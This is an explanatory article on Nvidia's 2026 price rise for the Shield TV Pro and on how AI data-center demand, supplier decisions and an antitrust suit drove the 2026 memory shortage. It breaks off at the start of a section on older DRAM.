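# The 2026 Nvidia Shield TV Pro price rise and the AI memory shortage

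## The price rise, the device and the memory inside it

The Nvidia Shield TV Pro is a small box that connects to a television and plays streaming video, games and files from a home network. It runs Android TV, Google's operating system for televisions. Nvidia, the American company whose processors run most of the world's AI systems, launched the current model in October 2019 and sold it in the United States for $199.99. At the start of October 2026, Nvidia raised the price to $299.99 without changing the hardware. It attributed the rise to the cost of components, including memory. Most of the technology press attributed the cost of memory to AI data centers, which buy memory chips in enormous quantities.

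Electronics usually get cheaper as they age, so a 50% price rise in a product's seventh year is odd, especially when the device contains so little of the memory that had supposedly become expensive. The Shield TV Pro has 3 gigabytes of working memory and 16 gigabytes of storage, less than most cheap phones. By the autumn of 2026, manufacturers were citing memory costs for price rises across consumer electronics. The Shield is a good test of that explanation because the device is simple, the price change is a round number and nothing else about the product changed.

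### How the news came out

Early on 2 October, Simons (2026) reported in *Not even the NVIDIA Shield TV Pro is safe from a huge price hike* that the electronics chain Best Buy was listing the box at $299.99 and Amazon at $300.26. The tip came from a Reddit forum for Shield owners. Simons cited no announcement from Nvidia. Simons's explanation, presented as a guess, was that the "RAM crisis", the press's name for the memory shortage, had probably raised what Nvidia paid for the box's memory and storage, and that Nvidia would have to charge more to keep the same profit margin. Simons then partly weakened this explanation by adding that a company earning so much from AI could hardly be worried about its profits.

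The same day, TechRadar's *The Nvidia Shield has been discontinued at last, but the Shield Pro lives on* quoted Nvidia as stating that "the cost of components, including memory, has increased substantially across the industry". Nvidia also confirmed that it had dropped the cheaper Shield TV, which had cost $149.99. Brecher's *Nvidia Shield TV Pro mit Chip der Nintendo Switch wird 50% teurer* pointed out that by 5 October Nvidia's own online store showed the Pro at $299, so the new price was Nvidia's and not just that of two retailers. Amazon presumably added the extra 27 cents itself.

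The exact date of the price rise is less certain than the reports suggest. Finn (2026), in *Even Nvidia's Shield TV Pro Couldn't Escape a $100 Price Hike*, thought that the price had gone up quietly some time in September and that Nvidia only confirmed it in October, in a statement to outlets such as the hardware site Wccftech. Finn gave no listing or screenshot from September. It is safest to treat 2 October as the day the press noticed the rise. The difference matters little, since memory prices had been rising for many months by then.

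In the sentence that TechRadar quoted, Nvidia referred to components in general and named memory as one of them. It gave no figures, did not mention AI and did not estimate how much of the $100 was due to memory. Reporters made the link to AI. TechRadar gave "AI" as the reason for both the price rise and the end of the cheaper model, and joked that Nvidia might like to find out who had made chips so expensive. *7-year-old Nvidia Shield TV Pro gets shocking 50% price hike* (Khullar, 2026) blamed the AI memory shortage in its headline. TweakTown's *NVIDIA raises SHIELD TV Pro price by 50% to $299.99* (2026) instead stressed that buyers were getting no new hardware for the money.

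The reporters had grounds for their inference. Apple, Amazon, Roku and Google had all raised the prices of their streaming players in the preceding months, and according to Finn, all four cited component costs, including memory. Many of the most expensive players went up by $50 to $100, and Nvidia's increase is at the top of that range. Still, the shared explanation is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company with other motives could raise its prices at the same time and cite the same cause.

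Reports from outside the United States differed. In Germany, Brecher found no offer below €329 on a price comparison site where the cheapest had been €219, a rise of €110, or 50%, which is almost exactly the American percentage. On the same day, Legouge (2026), in *Sept ans après sa sortie*, reported that the French price had not changed for the time being. Both findings can be true, because Brecher was tracking the cheapest offer among many shops, which can jump when one discounter sells out or reprices, and an official French price could easily have lagged behind. TechRadar's figures of £225 and AU$429 appear to be conversions of the dollar price, before tax, rather than prices seen in British or Australian shops, so they are not evidence of what the device cost there.

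### The device

Nvidia first used the Shield name in 2013. It had designed its Tegra chips for phones and tablets, but most phone makers did not want them. Olšan, in *Nvidia zdražila sedm let starý hardware o 50 %*, describes the Shield products as Nvidia's attempt to find another use for the chips: first a handheld games console with a folding screen, then a tablet, and in 2015 a television box. The box used the Tegra X1, which Nintendo also used in its first Switch console.

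Nvidia first marketed the box to gamers. It received ports of a few big-budget games, including the 2013 *Tomb Raider*, but according to Lon.TV's *In Appreciation of the Nvidia Shield's Decade of Longevity*, few developers adopted it, and Nvidia shifted its marketing to streaming. A 2017 version had a smaller case and, according to PhoneArena's *New Nvidia Shield TV and Shield TV Pro come with AI 4K upscaling*, no hardware upgrades.

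The 2019 model is the one on sale today. Its chip, the Tegra X1+, was billed as offering up to 25% more performance than the Tegra X1, with essentially the same architecture. Nvidia sold two versions. The cheaper Shield TV was a tube with 2 GB of memory and 8 GB of storage. The Pro kept the flat box design and has 3 GB of memory and 16 GB of storage. When the two first appeared in a shop in 2019, TweakTown also listed two USB 3.0 ports on the Pro and a built-in server for Plex, a program that organises a household's own films and music and streams them to other screens. Both models could use a small AI model to sharpen low-resolution video.

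In 2017, a Shield TV Pro with 500 GB of storage and a game controller already cost $299. Finn wrote that the Shield TV Pro is now "considerably more expensive than ever before", which is true of the 2019 model but not of every model sold under that name. The older price is a poor benchmark for component costs, though, because the early Pro's 500 GB of storage was a mechanical hard drive, which keeps data on spinning magnetic disks and contains far less of the kind of memory chip in short supply in 2026. Nvidia did know from the earlier model that some people would pay $299 for a Shield.

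Software updates explain why a seven-year-old box still has buyers. Most makers of Android devices stop issuing updates after a few years, but Nvidia has been updating the Shield since 2015. Shortly before the first box turned ten, HotHardware's *Shield TV Hits A Decade Of Android Updates* reported that the company had no plans to stop. In 2026 Nvidia released version 9.2.4 of its Shield software for both 2019 models. Engadget's *NVIDIA updates Shield TV after pledging further support* called it the first proper update in nearly a year and said it had few new features. In July 2026, when customers were asking why they could no longer find the cheaper model, Nvidia told Android Authority that the Pro remained available and that it was still supporting the platform.

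Part of the reason is technical. Each new version of Android requires a device maker to rework the code through which the operating system controls the chip, and most of that code is proprietary to the chip's designer. A company that buys its processor from someone else has to wait for the supplier, which may have lost interest. Android Central's *The NVIDIA Shield TV is still one of the best Android devices* argues that Nvidia controls the Shield's future because it designed the Tegra chip itself. In an interview relayed by PC Gamer's *Everybody who worked at Nvidia in the early days*, Andrew Bell, Nvidia's senior vice-president for hardware engineering, gave a reason why the company chooses to keep supporting the device: "Selfishly, a little bit, we built Shield for ourselves."

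Bell also said the box is intended for people who want a premium experience, and those who still buy it fit that description. They keep film collections on their own drives, stream games from Nvidia's GeForce Now service, or run emulators, which are programs that imitate old consoles. Nvidia's list of software fixes reflects these uses. It includes repairs for USB disks that showed up as corrupted, network folders that displayed the wrong capacity, and a crash in GeForce Now. Simons noted that the Pro is one of the few Android TV boxes with a 64-bit version of Android, which suits games and emulators. Simons also noted that owners would struggle to find a replacement that matches it, with Google's TV Streamer and Walmart's Onn 4K Pro as the nearest candidates.

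Brecher, citing the technology site Ars Technica, wrote that stocks of the Pro had run low in the months before the price rise and that the higher price was supposed to let Nvidia make it in larger numbers again. If so, Nvidia is still making the Pro and has to buy memory for it at 2026 prices. The cost explanation would be very hard to believe if Nvidia were selling from a large stock made in 2024.

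### The memory terms

The Shield contains two kinds of memory. DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is the working memory, which holds whatever the processor is using. It stores data as electric charges that leak away within a fraction of a second unless the chip refreshes them, so its contents are lost when the power goes off. NAND flash is the storage memory, which holds the operating system, the apps and any downloaded files. It traps charge in insulated cells, so it keeps data for years without power.

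LPDDR is the low-power form of DRAM used in phones, tablets and small boxes, and the number after the name marks the generation. LPDDR5 and LPDDR5X have succeeded LPDDR4 and its lower-power variant, LPDDR4X. The Tegra X1 dates from 2015, in the LPDDR4 era. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is DRAM for AI processors. Manufacturers stack several DRAM chips and mount the stack beside the processor so that data can move quickly between the two. HBM and the LPDDR4 in a television box sell to different customers, but both are made on silicon wafers, and a wafer used for one cannot be used for the other.

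An eMMC is a small package that holds NAND flash and the controller chip that manages it. Device makers solder it straight onto the circuit board, mostly in cheap or older products.

Manufacturers list a device's memory in gigabytes (GB), but the memory trade often prices chips by the gigabit (Gb). One gigabyte is 8 gigabits, so the Pro's 3 GB of DRAM is 24 Gb and its 16 GB of flash is 128 Gb. Multiplying a price per gigabit by the number of gigabytes gives one-eighth of the correct cost.

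Memory also has two kinds of price. The contract price is what memory makers and their large customers agree on for a month or a quarter at a time. The spot price is what buyers pay on the open market for immediate delivery. Spot prices react within days and make the headlines, but most memory is sold under contract. Well before the Shield's price rose, TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm that tracks both kinds, wrote that memory had entered a strong upward pricing cycle and that the cost was forcing brands to raise retail prices. Nvidia does not publish what it pays for the Shield's memory, so outsiders can only estimate it from market prices.

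### Four premises

The explanation that AI made the Shield more expensive requires four separate claims to be true, and any one of them could be false even if the other three are true.

1. AI demand made memory scarce. Prices of DRAM and flash have gone up and down in cycles for decades, often because manufacturers cut production after a glut. The premise requires that data centers, and not just another turn of the cycle, were behind the shortage of 2026.

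2. The scarcity reached the old memory types in this box. AI processors do not use LPDDR4 or eMMC, so the shortage needs some route from the newest chips to the oldest. Olšan suggests one, that manufacturers stopped supplying old types in order to make newer ones. Nvidia has run into trouble of this kind elsewhere: Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA Discontinues Older Jetson Modules With LPDDR4 Memory*, reports that it ended older versions of Jetson, its small computers for robots and other machines, as the supply of DRAM got worse.

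3. The extra cost is large beside a $100 rise. Here the doubts are strongest. Olšan points to Nintendo, which raised its Switch 2 console from $450 to $500 on 1 September 2026 and also cited memory. The Switch 2 has four times as much DRAM as the Shield TV Pro and sixteen times as much flash, yet its price went up by half as much. Old memory may cost more per gigabit than new memory, or Nintendo may have absorbed part of its own increase, but the comparison needs an answer.

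4. Nvidia passed that cost on rather than acting for other reasons. Economists call the share of a cost increase that ends up in the retail price the pass-through. If memory added $40 to the cost of a Shield and Nvidia raised the price by $40, the pass-through would be 100%; a $100 rise on the same $40 would be 250%, and the cost of memory could not by itself account for the other $60. Olšan suspects that Nvidia may have lost interest in the box and wants to earn more from what remains before it disappears.

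## How AI demand made memory scarce, and for how long

Memory became scarce because AI companies wanted far more of it than before, and manufacturers had few ways to increase production quickly. The shortage started with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the kind used in AI processors. It spread to ordinary DRAM, which here means every kind except HBM, because manufacturers can switch wafers from one product to another.

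### A few makers and a limited number of wafers

Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the world's DRAM. Together they took 87% of the industry's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to the TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). China's CXMT is a distant fourth, with 9.5% in the second quarter, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). A few Taiwanese firms that specialise in older types of DRAM take most of the rest.

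Floor space and machinery limit how many wafers a memory factory can process in a month, but makers can get more memory from each wafer by moving to newer processes, which pack the memory cells more tightly. In March 2026, TrendForce predicted in *DRAM Industry Analysis-1Q26* that most supply growth would come this way. Six months later, in *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26*, it predicted the same for the big three makers through 2027, with only modest increases in the number of wafers.

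DRAM production was still growing, but demand from AI data centers rose faster. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, expected world DRAM output to rise by about 24% in 2026, according to SemiMedia.

### Why HBM uses so many wafers

A gigabyte of HBM takes up much more wafer space than a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. On Micron's earnings call for the first quarter of its 2026 financial year, chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra said that HBM had a "three-to-one trade ratio with DDR5", the current standard for memory in PCs and servers (*Primary documents*, a wiki page of memory makers' statements). S&P Global (2026) reports that a later Micron presentation put the ratio at more than three to one and rising.

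Both figures come from Micron, which benefits when customers believe that memory is hard to make, but the physical reasons behind them are sound. Saleem reports in *You Can Blame LPDDR5X For Smartphone Price Increases In 2026* that an HBM chip is 35% to 45% larger than a comparable ordinary one, partly because it needs room for the vertical connections through the stack. Manufacturers also lose chips in assembly, since one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. As an illustration, if each of twelve layers had a 95% chance of surviving assembly, only 54% of stacks would work. These losses and a 40% larger chip alone would bring the ratio to about 2.6 to one.

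A maker that moves 10 of every 100 wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM gets about as many gigabytes from those 10 as it would from 3.3 wafers of ordinary DRAM. Its total output in gigabytes falls by almost 7%, although it processes the same number of wafers.

Makers accepted this because HBM earned them more per wafer. Saleem, citing TrendForce, reports that in the second quarter of 2025 HBM3E, then the newest generation on sale, cost four times as much as DDR5. A wafer of HBM yielded a third of the output at four times the price, so it brought in about a third more revenue than a wafer of DDR5. *Total Recall*, Naji's report for the investment bank William Blair, also attributes the makers' move towards HBM to higher revenue and profit per wafer.

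In 2026 this advantage disappeared. Micron had allocated its entire 2026 supply of HBM by the end of 2025, before most of the rise in ordinary DRAM prices. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* found that HBM was selling at close to the same price as ordinary DRAM by the second quarter. Because a wafer yields only a third as much HBM as ordinary DRAM, at equal prices it earns a third as much. ICTbusiness' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26*, which relays Counterpoint's research, reports that HBM prices had fallen over the year.

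The popular account, in which HBM takes the wafers that phones and PCs need, therefore explains how the shortage began better than it explains why it got so much worse in 2026. Counterpoint's third-quarter figures, reported in the Chinese news article *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (凤凰网, 2026), also support this. HBM revenue nearly doubled in a year, but its share of all DRAM revenue fell. Revenue from DDR memory, the kind in PCs and ordinary servers, rose by 500%, and revenue from LPDDR rose by almost 400%.

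### Ordinary servers and data-center drives

Much of the new demand came from servers without AI processors. Companies train language models on large clusters of accelerators, the specialised processors that do most AI computing. Running the trained models, called inference, also requires general-purpose servers to handle requests, store data and run software. AI agents, which use other programs to carry out tasks in many steps, add to that need. Counterpoint estimates that AI data centers used to have four accelerators for every general-purpose processor and now have two, with the ratio moving towards one to one.

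General-purpose servers use RDIMMs, plug-in boards carrying ordinary DRAM chips. TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) describes how cloud companies, which had been buying HBM, LPDDR5X and the largest RDIMMs for AI servers, began ordering RDIMMs of many sizes. They then competed directly with buyers of everyday memory.

The makers gave these orders priority. A TrendForce survey from March 2026, reprinted in EMSNow's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26*, attributes this to the higher profits on server DRAM. It also found that suppliers had cut shipments to PC makers. In June, Counterpoint expected servers to account for 56% of global memory spending in 2026, up from 37% in 2025, according to The Korea Times (2026). It also expected the whole market to grow 4.2-fold, to $975 billion. These forecasts imply that spending on server memory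 would rise more than sixfold and spending on other memory would nearly triple.

Flash memory became scarce in a similar way. Data centers store files on enterprise SSDs, which are large, fast drives built from NAND flash. In Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026), TrendForce projects that demand for these drives, measured in bits, will grow by more than 80% in 2026, and says buyers have already reserved most of the extra supply. Revenue at the five largest NAND brands rose 77% from the first quarter to the second, according to NewMaxx's *Combined Revenue of Top Five NAND Flash Brands Rises 77% QoQ* (2026).

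The DRAM shortage also made NAND flash scarcer. TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) reports that manufacturers were converting some NAND production lines to DRAM because they expected better profits from DRAM, even though NAND orders already far exceeded what they could produce.

### Contracts, and what is left for everyone else

Large buyers protected themselves with long-term agreements, which reserve supply for a year or more. Borecraft's *Adata says DRAM and NAND are up 40% in Q2* describes reports that SK hynix was close to a multi-year deal with Microsoft and was discussing a five-year one with Google. It also quotes Adata, a Taiwanese company that builds memory modules, as saying that major customers had already secured output for 2027.

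Such contracts leave less memory for other buyers when demand rises again, even though the contracts themselves don't use any up. If contracts reserve 50 of every 100 chips and the same customers then order another 10, everyone else has 40 chips instead of 50, a fifth fewer. Evertiq reports something similar in the third quarter of 2026. North American cloud companies signed long-term agreements and then ordered more RDIMMs. TrendForce gives those extra orders as the main reason contract prices rose that quarter.

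Buyers without such contracts could not simply refuse the higher prices, because memory makers ration their output in a shortage and a customer that rejects the asking price risks a smaller allocation. TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026) reports that cloud companies' willingness to pay more led other customers to do the same to secure their supply. PC makers whose allocations fell short had to buy the remainder at higher prices, some of it from module vendors. Suppliers also narrowed the price gaps between products through what TrendForce calls catch-up pricing, raising prices faster on the kinds of memory that had lagged behind.

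By the end of June, the shortage had spread from HBM and premium DRAM to virtually every category of memory, according to *Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26* (Han, 2026). AI demand could therefore raise memory prices for a manufacturer of toys or televisions, even if it bought none of the types of memory that AI companies want.

Memory became a major expense for the cloud companies too. In August 2026, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that DRAM and NAND would account for 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. TrendForce expected total capital spending, which covers lasting assets such as buildings and equipment, to rise by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027.

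The estimate for 2027 implies that the cloud companies would spend less than in 2026 on buildings, power equipment and the non-memory parts of their computers, despite a construction boom. If their capital spending was 100 in 2025, it would be 198 in 2026 and 297 in 2027. Memory would account for 93 of that in 2026 and 202 in 2027, so spending on everything else would fall from 105 to 95. This is possible if memory prices crowd out other purchases, but the 68% share for 2027 is a forecast that depends on very high prices. The 47% share for 2026 is easier to believe, and it is enough to explain why these companies dominate negotiations with the memory makers.

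### Nvidia's part in the demand

Nvidia's AI business is one of the main sources of demand for HBM. Its Blackwell accelerators use HBM3E, and the newer Vera Rubin systems use HBM4. Naji puts the speed of one HBM3E stack at 1.2 to 1.3 terabytes per second, compared with 50 to 100 gigabytes per second for a DDR5 module, and HBM4 exceeds 2 terabytes per second. S&P Global reports that Micron began shipping HBM4 for Vera Rubin in March 2026 and was increasing shipments about twice as fast as it had with the previous generation.

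Nvidia also needs large amounts of low-power memory, because the server processors it designs to work alongside its accelerators use LPDDR5X. According to Counterpoint, each processor socket in a Vera Rubin rack has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation. One of these processors has as much working memory as 500 Shield TV Pros. TelecomLive's *Global DRAM revenue surges 80% sequentially in 1Q26, nears $100 bn milestone* quotes Counterpoint as naming HBM and the growing use of low-power DRAM in AI data centers among the drivers of the DRAM market's growth in early 2026.

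Vera Rubin also added to the demand for flash. In July, TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) cited the platform's launch as one reason NAND makers were shifting capacity to enterprise SSDs.

Nvidia is only partly responsible for the shortage. TrendForce describes servers with Intel or AMD x86 processors as the main memory platform for AI agents, and cloud companies fill those servers with RDIMMs whether or not they buy anything from Nvidia. TrendForce also noted that one of Nvidia's workstation cards, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, had not produced the expected surge in demand for graphics memory. Still, Nvidia's AI products clearly help raise the price it pays for memory in its other products, including the Shield.

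### How far prices rose

TrendForce estimates how much contract prices change from one quarter to the next. The table uses its settled figures where they exist. The others are forecasts, except the DRAM figure for the third quarter of 2026, which TrendForce labelled an estimate in the autumn.

| Quarter | Ordinary DRAM | Status | NAND flash | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | +45–50% | Settled | – | – |
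| Q1 2026 | +93–98% | Settled | +55–60% | Forecast |
| Q2 2026 | +58–63% | Forecast | +70–75% | Forecast |
| Q3 2026 | +13–18% | Estimate | +10–15% | Forecast |
| Q4 2026 | +10–15% | Forecast | +15–20% | Forecast |

Each increase applies to a price that the earlier ones have already raised, so the percentages have to be multiplied and not added. Using the midpoints for DRAM:

1.475 × 1.955 × 1.605 × 1.155 × 1.125 ≈ 6.0

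Ordinary DRAM would thus cost about six times as much at the end of 2026 as in the third quarter of 2025 (5.5 times using the low ends of the ranges, 6.6 using the high ends). When Nvidia's price rise became known at the start of October, the increases up to the third quarter had already multiplied the price by 5.3. The increases in the two settled quarters alone multiplied it by 2.9.

The rises forecast for the four quarters of 2026 would together multiply NAND prices by about 3.6. The autumn table that Evertiq reprinted gives the third-quarter rise as "18~13%", evidently a misprint. If TrendForce meant 13% to 18%, the multiple would be 3.7.

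Counterpoint's revenue data appear consistent with TrendForce's DRAM prices. Counterpoint found that revenue from DDR memory was six times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. By TrendForce's figures, prices rose by a factor of 5.3, which implies that the amount sold grew by about 12%. That growth is plausible because factories could add little output that year.

Other estimates are higher. 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), a Chinese financial news item, cites reports collected by TrendForce that put DRAM price increases at about 80%, 40% and 20% in the last three quarters of 2026. With the two settled figures, these would make the total rise nearly ninefold. The sixfold figure is safer to use, because the 40% for the third quarter is hard to reconcile with total DRAM revenue, which grew by only 24.5% while sales of the new HBM4 were increasing.

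These are averages over many products and customers. The price of a particular type of memory can rise by much more or less than the average, and a company with a good contract may pay well below the market price.

### Other explanations for the shortage

The shortage could simply be part of the usual memory cycle. When prices are high, manufacturers build factories. The factories open a few years later, often at the same time, and prices collapse. Manufacturers then cut production and investment until memory becomes scarce again. The most recent collapse led SK hynix and Micron to announce production cuts within three weeks of each other in late 2022, and Samsung followed in April 2023, according to LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit* (2026).

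Those cuts probably made the present shortage worse, because companies that put off investment in 2023 have less capacity in 2026. According to Counterpoint Research's *Micron Achieves Record Performance Amid Surging Memory Prices*, the 2025 price rise began when manufacturers discontinued older types of memory, including LPDDR4, and then spread to all ordinary DRAM. The first increases therefore did not come directly from data centers.

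In 2026, memory prices kept rising even though TrendForce reported weak demand for PCs and phones. An ordinary recovery, in which PC and phone makers buy more memory because they are selling more devices, cannot explain this. Servers' share of spending rose by 19 percentage points in a single year, as one would expect if data centers were outbidding other buyers.

Buyers made the shortage worse by stockpiling. When companies expect a shortage, they order more than they currently need, which helps cause it. TrendForce found buyers hoarding enterprise SSDs at the beginning of 2026 and PC makers building up stocks aggressively in the first half of the year. In the autumn, PC makers were still buying heavily because they expected supply to be tight in 2027. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much of the demand was stockpiling. Buyers had reason to hoard only because they thought data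 centers would take the supply, so stockpiling is better understood as magnifying the AI demand than as a separate cause. It matters more for the future, because companies with full warehouses can suddenly stop ordering.

In April 2026, TechInsights' *$1.6 Trillion in Profit* (2026) projected that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron would together earn $1.6 trillion in operating income from DRAM between 2026 and 2028, on about $2 trillion of revenue, a margin of roughly 80%. TechInsights had raised its revenue forecast, and it attributed the increase entirely to the makers' pricing power, noting that the cost of making each bit was still falling. Scarcity rather than production cost therefore drove the price up, and most of the extra money became profit.

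High profits alone do not show that the makers created the scarcity, because any producer with memory to sell earns a great deal in a shortage, whatever caused it. CXMT, the Chinese maker, reported a gross margin of 89.5% for the third quarter, according to 박 (2026), *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*. Nobody accuses CXMT in the American lawsuit described below, yet it profits from the shortage just as the big three do.

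Some evidence suggests that suppliers held back output. TrendForce wrote in March that they were limiting the supply of drives for PCs to keep prices up, and in July it referred to "disciplined production cuts" in memory for consumer electronics. In October, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cited industry sources who expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters, but TrendForce expected shipments to grow in the fourth quarter. Both can be right only if Han's sources meant the supply left for buyers without long-term contracts.

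#### The price-fixing suit

In June 2026, seventeen consumers and small businesses sued Samsung, SK hynix and Micron in a federal court in California. They allege that the three companies conspired to restrict the supply of ordinary DRAM. TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Face U.S. Class-Action Lawsuit* (2026) describes the alleged pretext as making more HBM for AI. If this is true, AI demand would explain only part of the shortage.

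The companies asked the court to dismiss the case. Law360's *Samsung, Other Chipmakers Want Price-Fixing Suit Tossed* reports that they called it a "repackaged version" of an earlier suit, which an appeals court had rejected. Judge Noël Wise refused to dismiss the case on 14 November. At this stage, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decides only whether they make a conspiracy plausible, so the ruling does not establish that one existed.

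Wise agreed with the companies that the move to HBM did not by itself suggest a conspiracy, because the plaintiffs' own complaint describes HBM as more profitable when the move began. Competitors may lawfully make the same sensible decision. Other conduct was harder to explain as independent self-interest. According to the plaintiffs, all three companies decided within one quarter of 2025 to stop making mainstream DDR4, and none meaningfully expanded production of ordinary DRAM despite record prices. Samsung and Micron delayed or halted new factories, and Micron closed Crucial, its consumer memory brand, when prices were high.

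The plaintiffs also allege that in January 2026 all three companies began asking customers nearly identical questions before selling to them. The companies offered the boom in AI demand as an innocent explanation, which Wise rejected because the boom had started years earlier. Price data make the timing seem less suspicious, because the severe shortage of ordinary DRAM began only in the last quarter of 2025. In early February, TrendForce wrote that suppliers had to assess customers' actual demand before dividing up their output. A supplier worried about hoarding has good reason to ask what an order is for, but the companies will still have to explain why their questions were so alike.

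The industry's history gives the accusation some weight. American prosecutors began investigating DRAM makers in 2002. Several companies and twelve individuals later pleaded guilty to fixing prices and paid more than $730 million in fines, according to the State of Delaware's *Attorney General Carl C. Danberg Announces Lawsuit Against DRAM Manufacturers* (2006). Micron avoided criminal charges by cooperating. In the new case, the companies have until 7 December 2026 to respond to the complaint, and the first case management conference is on 12 January 2027.

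Even if a conspiracy were proven, AI demand would still be part of the explanation. Restricting supply raises prices this much only if some customers are willing to keep buying, and the cloud companies were. A conspiracy would explain why the makers did not produce more to meet that demand, and it would shift much of the responsibility for the price increases from the buyers to the sellers. On the evidence so far, AI demand was the main cause of the 2026 shortage, and the earlier cuts and the hoarding made it worse. How much the makers did to prolong it is for the court to decide.

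### New factories and the outlook for 2027 and 2028

To expand, a memory maker must first build a cleanroom, a large hall where the air is filtered to keep dust from ruining the chips. It must then install the machines and adjust the process until enough of the chips work. This takes years, and the company has to commit billions of dollars without knowing what memory will sell for when the factory opens. After the last glut, makers have reason to be cautious even if they are not colluding.

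Counterpoint does not expect the main new DRAM factories to start production until 2028. TrendForce thought NAND capacity was unlikely to increase meaningfully before late 2027 or 2028. Until then, memory makers can increase output by using newer processes, buying existing cleanrooms or taking over space from other products. Chinese manufacturers could ease the shortage earlier. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) links to a report that most of China's planned new capacity should become available within two years and may push down contract prices.

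On 18 November 2026, TrendForce forecast that ordinary DRAM prices would rise by another 5% to 10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3% to 8% in the second, and 0% to 5% in each of the last two. The midpoints compound to an increase of about 19% over the year, on top of the sixfold rise by the end of 2026. TrendForce expects slower growth because long-term agreements now cap the price of nearly half the memory that customers buy, and because PC and phone makers are approaching the limit of what they can afford.

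Counterpoint is somewhat more optimistic for buyers, expecting smaller increases through the first quarter of 2027 and stable prices from about the middle of that year. Around the middle of 2026, according to Bloomingbit, it also warned that prices could fall in the second half of 2027 if new capacity arrived faster than demand grew, and it could not rule out a sharp fall. By November it was emphasising that prices would stay strong in 2027 because the main factories would not be ready and long-term contracts would support prices.

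Samsung expects the shortage to last longer, possibly until 2028. In August, Amir (2026) reported the company's warning and its rising profits in *Samsung warns RAM-pocalypse could last until 2028*. Samsung knows its own factory plans better than any analyst, but it also benefits when customers fear a long shortage and sign contracts early. In *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*, Han (2026) also expected the imbalance to worsen in 2027 as suppliers signed more long-term agreements.

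HBM could worsen the memory shortage again. Counterpoint expects its price to rise sharply in 2027, and TrendForce forecasts $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for HBM4. Because HBM needs about three times as much wafer space per gigabit as ordinary DRAM, a price of $5.50 would bring in about as much per wafer as ordinary DRAM at $1.83. Counterpoint put the average price of all DRAM at $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter of 2026, so makers would have a strong financial reason to move more wafers to HBM only if its price reached or exceeded the top of TrendForce's range.

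Forecasts of the memory market call for caution, because TrendForce and Counterpoint both underestimated the shortage as it worsened. For the last quarter of 2025, TrendForce first predicted an increase of 8% to 13% in DRAM prices, then 18% to 23%, and the settled figure was 45% to 50%. Counterpoint expected in 2025 that the whole memory market would exceed $400 billion in 2026, and by June 2026 it was projecting $975 billion. Both firms could just as easily miss the moment when stockpiling ends and orders drop.

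The forecasters disagree mostly about when prices will stop rising. TrendForce does not forecast a fall in any quarter of 2027, and a shortage that lasts until 2028 would give memory makers little reason to cut prices. Of the outcomes forecast, only the correction Counterpoint warns of would make ordinary DRAM noticeably cheaper before 2028. If prices level off in mid-2027, device manufacturers will still be paying at least six times what they paid in the summer of 2025.

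## Why the older memory in the Shield became expensive

The Shield TV Pro uses types of memory that were current in phones around 2015. The big manufacturers had decided to stop making them before the worst of the shortage, and their withdrawal pushed prices up in 2025. AI demand pushed prices much higher in 2026, when newer memory became expensive too and few factories had room to make the old kind.

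### The memory chips in the Shield

Closely related devices suggest that the 2019 Shield TV Pro uses LPDDR4 or LPDDR4X for working memory and eMMC for storage, but the exact parts are unconfirmed. NVIDIA's *SHIELD TV Pro Product Specs* lists "3 GB RAM" in its processor entry without giving the type, and there seems to be no published teardown of this model.

*NVIDIA Reveals New SHIELD TV* (Shilov, 2019), published at the launch, lists LPDDR4 memory for the 2015 and 2017 Shields but gives only the memory capacities of the 2019 models. The Nintendo Switch Lite, a games console, provides better evidence of the type of memory in the 2019 Pro. LineageOS, a volunteer-made version of Android, identifies the Pro's Tegra X1+ chip by its engineering name, T210b01. In its *Nintendo Switch Lite Teardown*, the repair company iFixit found what it presumed to be a custom version of that chip beside two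 Samsung LPDDR4X chips.

The best guide to the storage is the 2017 Shield, which had the same capacities as the 2019 Pro and almost the same code name ("darcy", against "mdarcy"). TechInfoDepot's wiki page on the 2017 model, *nVIDIA Shield (P2897)*, lists a 16 GB eMMC from SanDisk. It also lists the working memory as DDR3, which is probably a mistake, because it contradicts Shilov and because Switchbrew's *Tegra X1* lists only LPDDR3 and LPDDR4 as memory that the original chip supports. Nvidia may have changed suppliers since 2019, so a Shield made in 2026 could contain different parts from one made at launch.

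Nvidia cannot switch the Shield to newer DRAM without redesigning its processor. The memory controller, a circuit built into the processor, exchanges data with the DRAM. Each generation of DRAM has its own voltages, timing and commands, so a controller built for LPDDR4 cannot operate LPDDR5X. A redesign would make little sense for a seven-year-old box that sells in small numbers.

The storage is more flexible. The controller inside an eMMC hides the details of the flash from the processor, so the manufacturer can use a different kind of flash and the eMMC will still work as an ordinary 16 GB drive in the Shield.

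### How manufacturers withdrew the old DRAM

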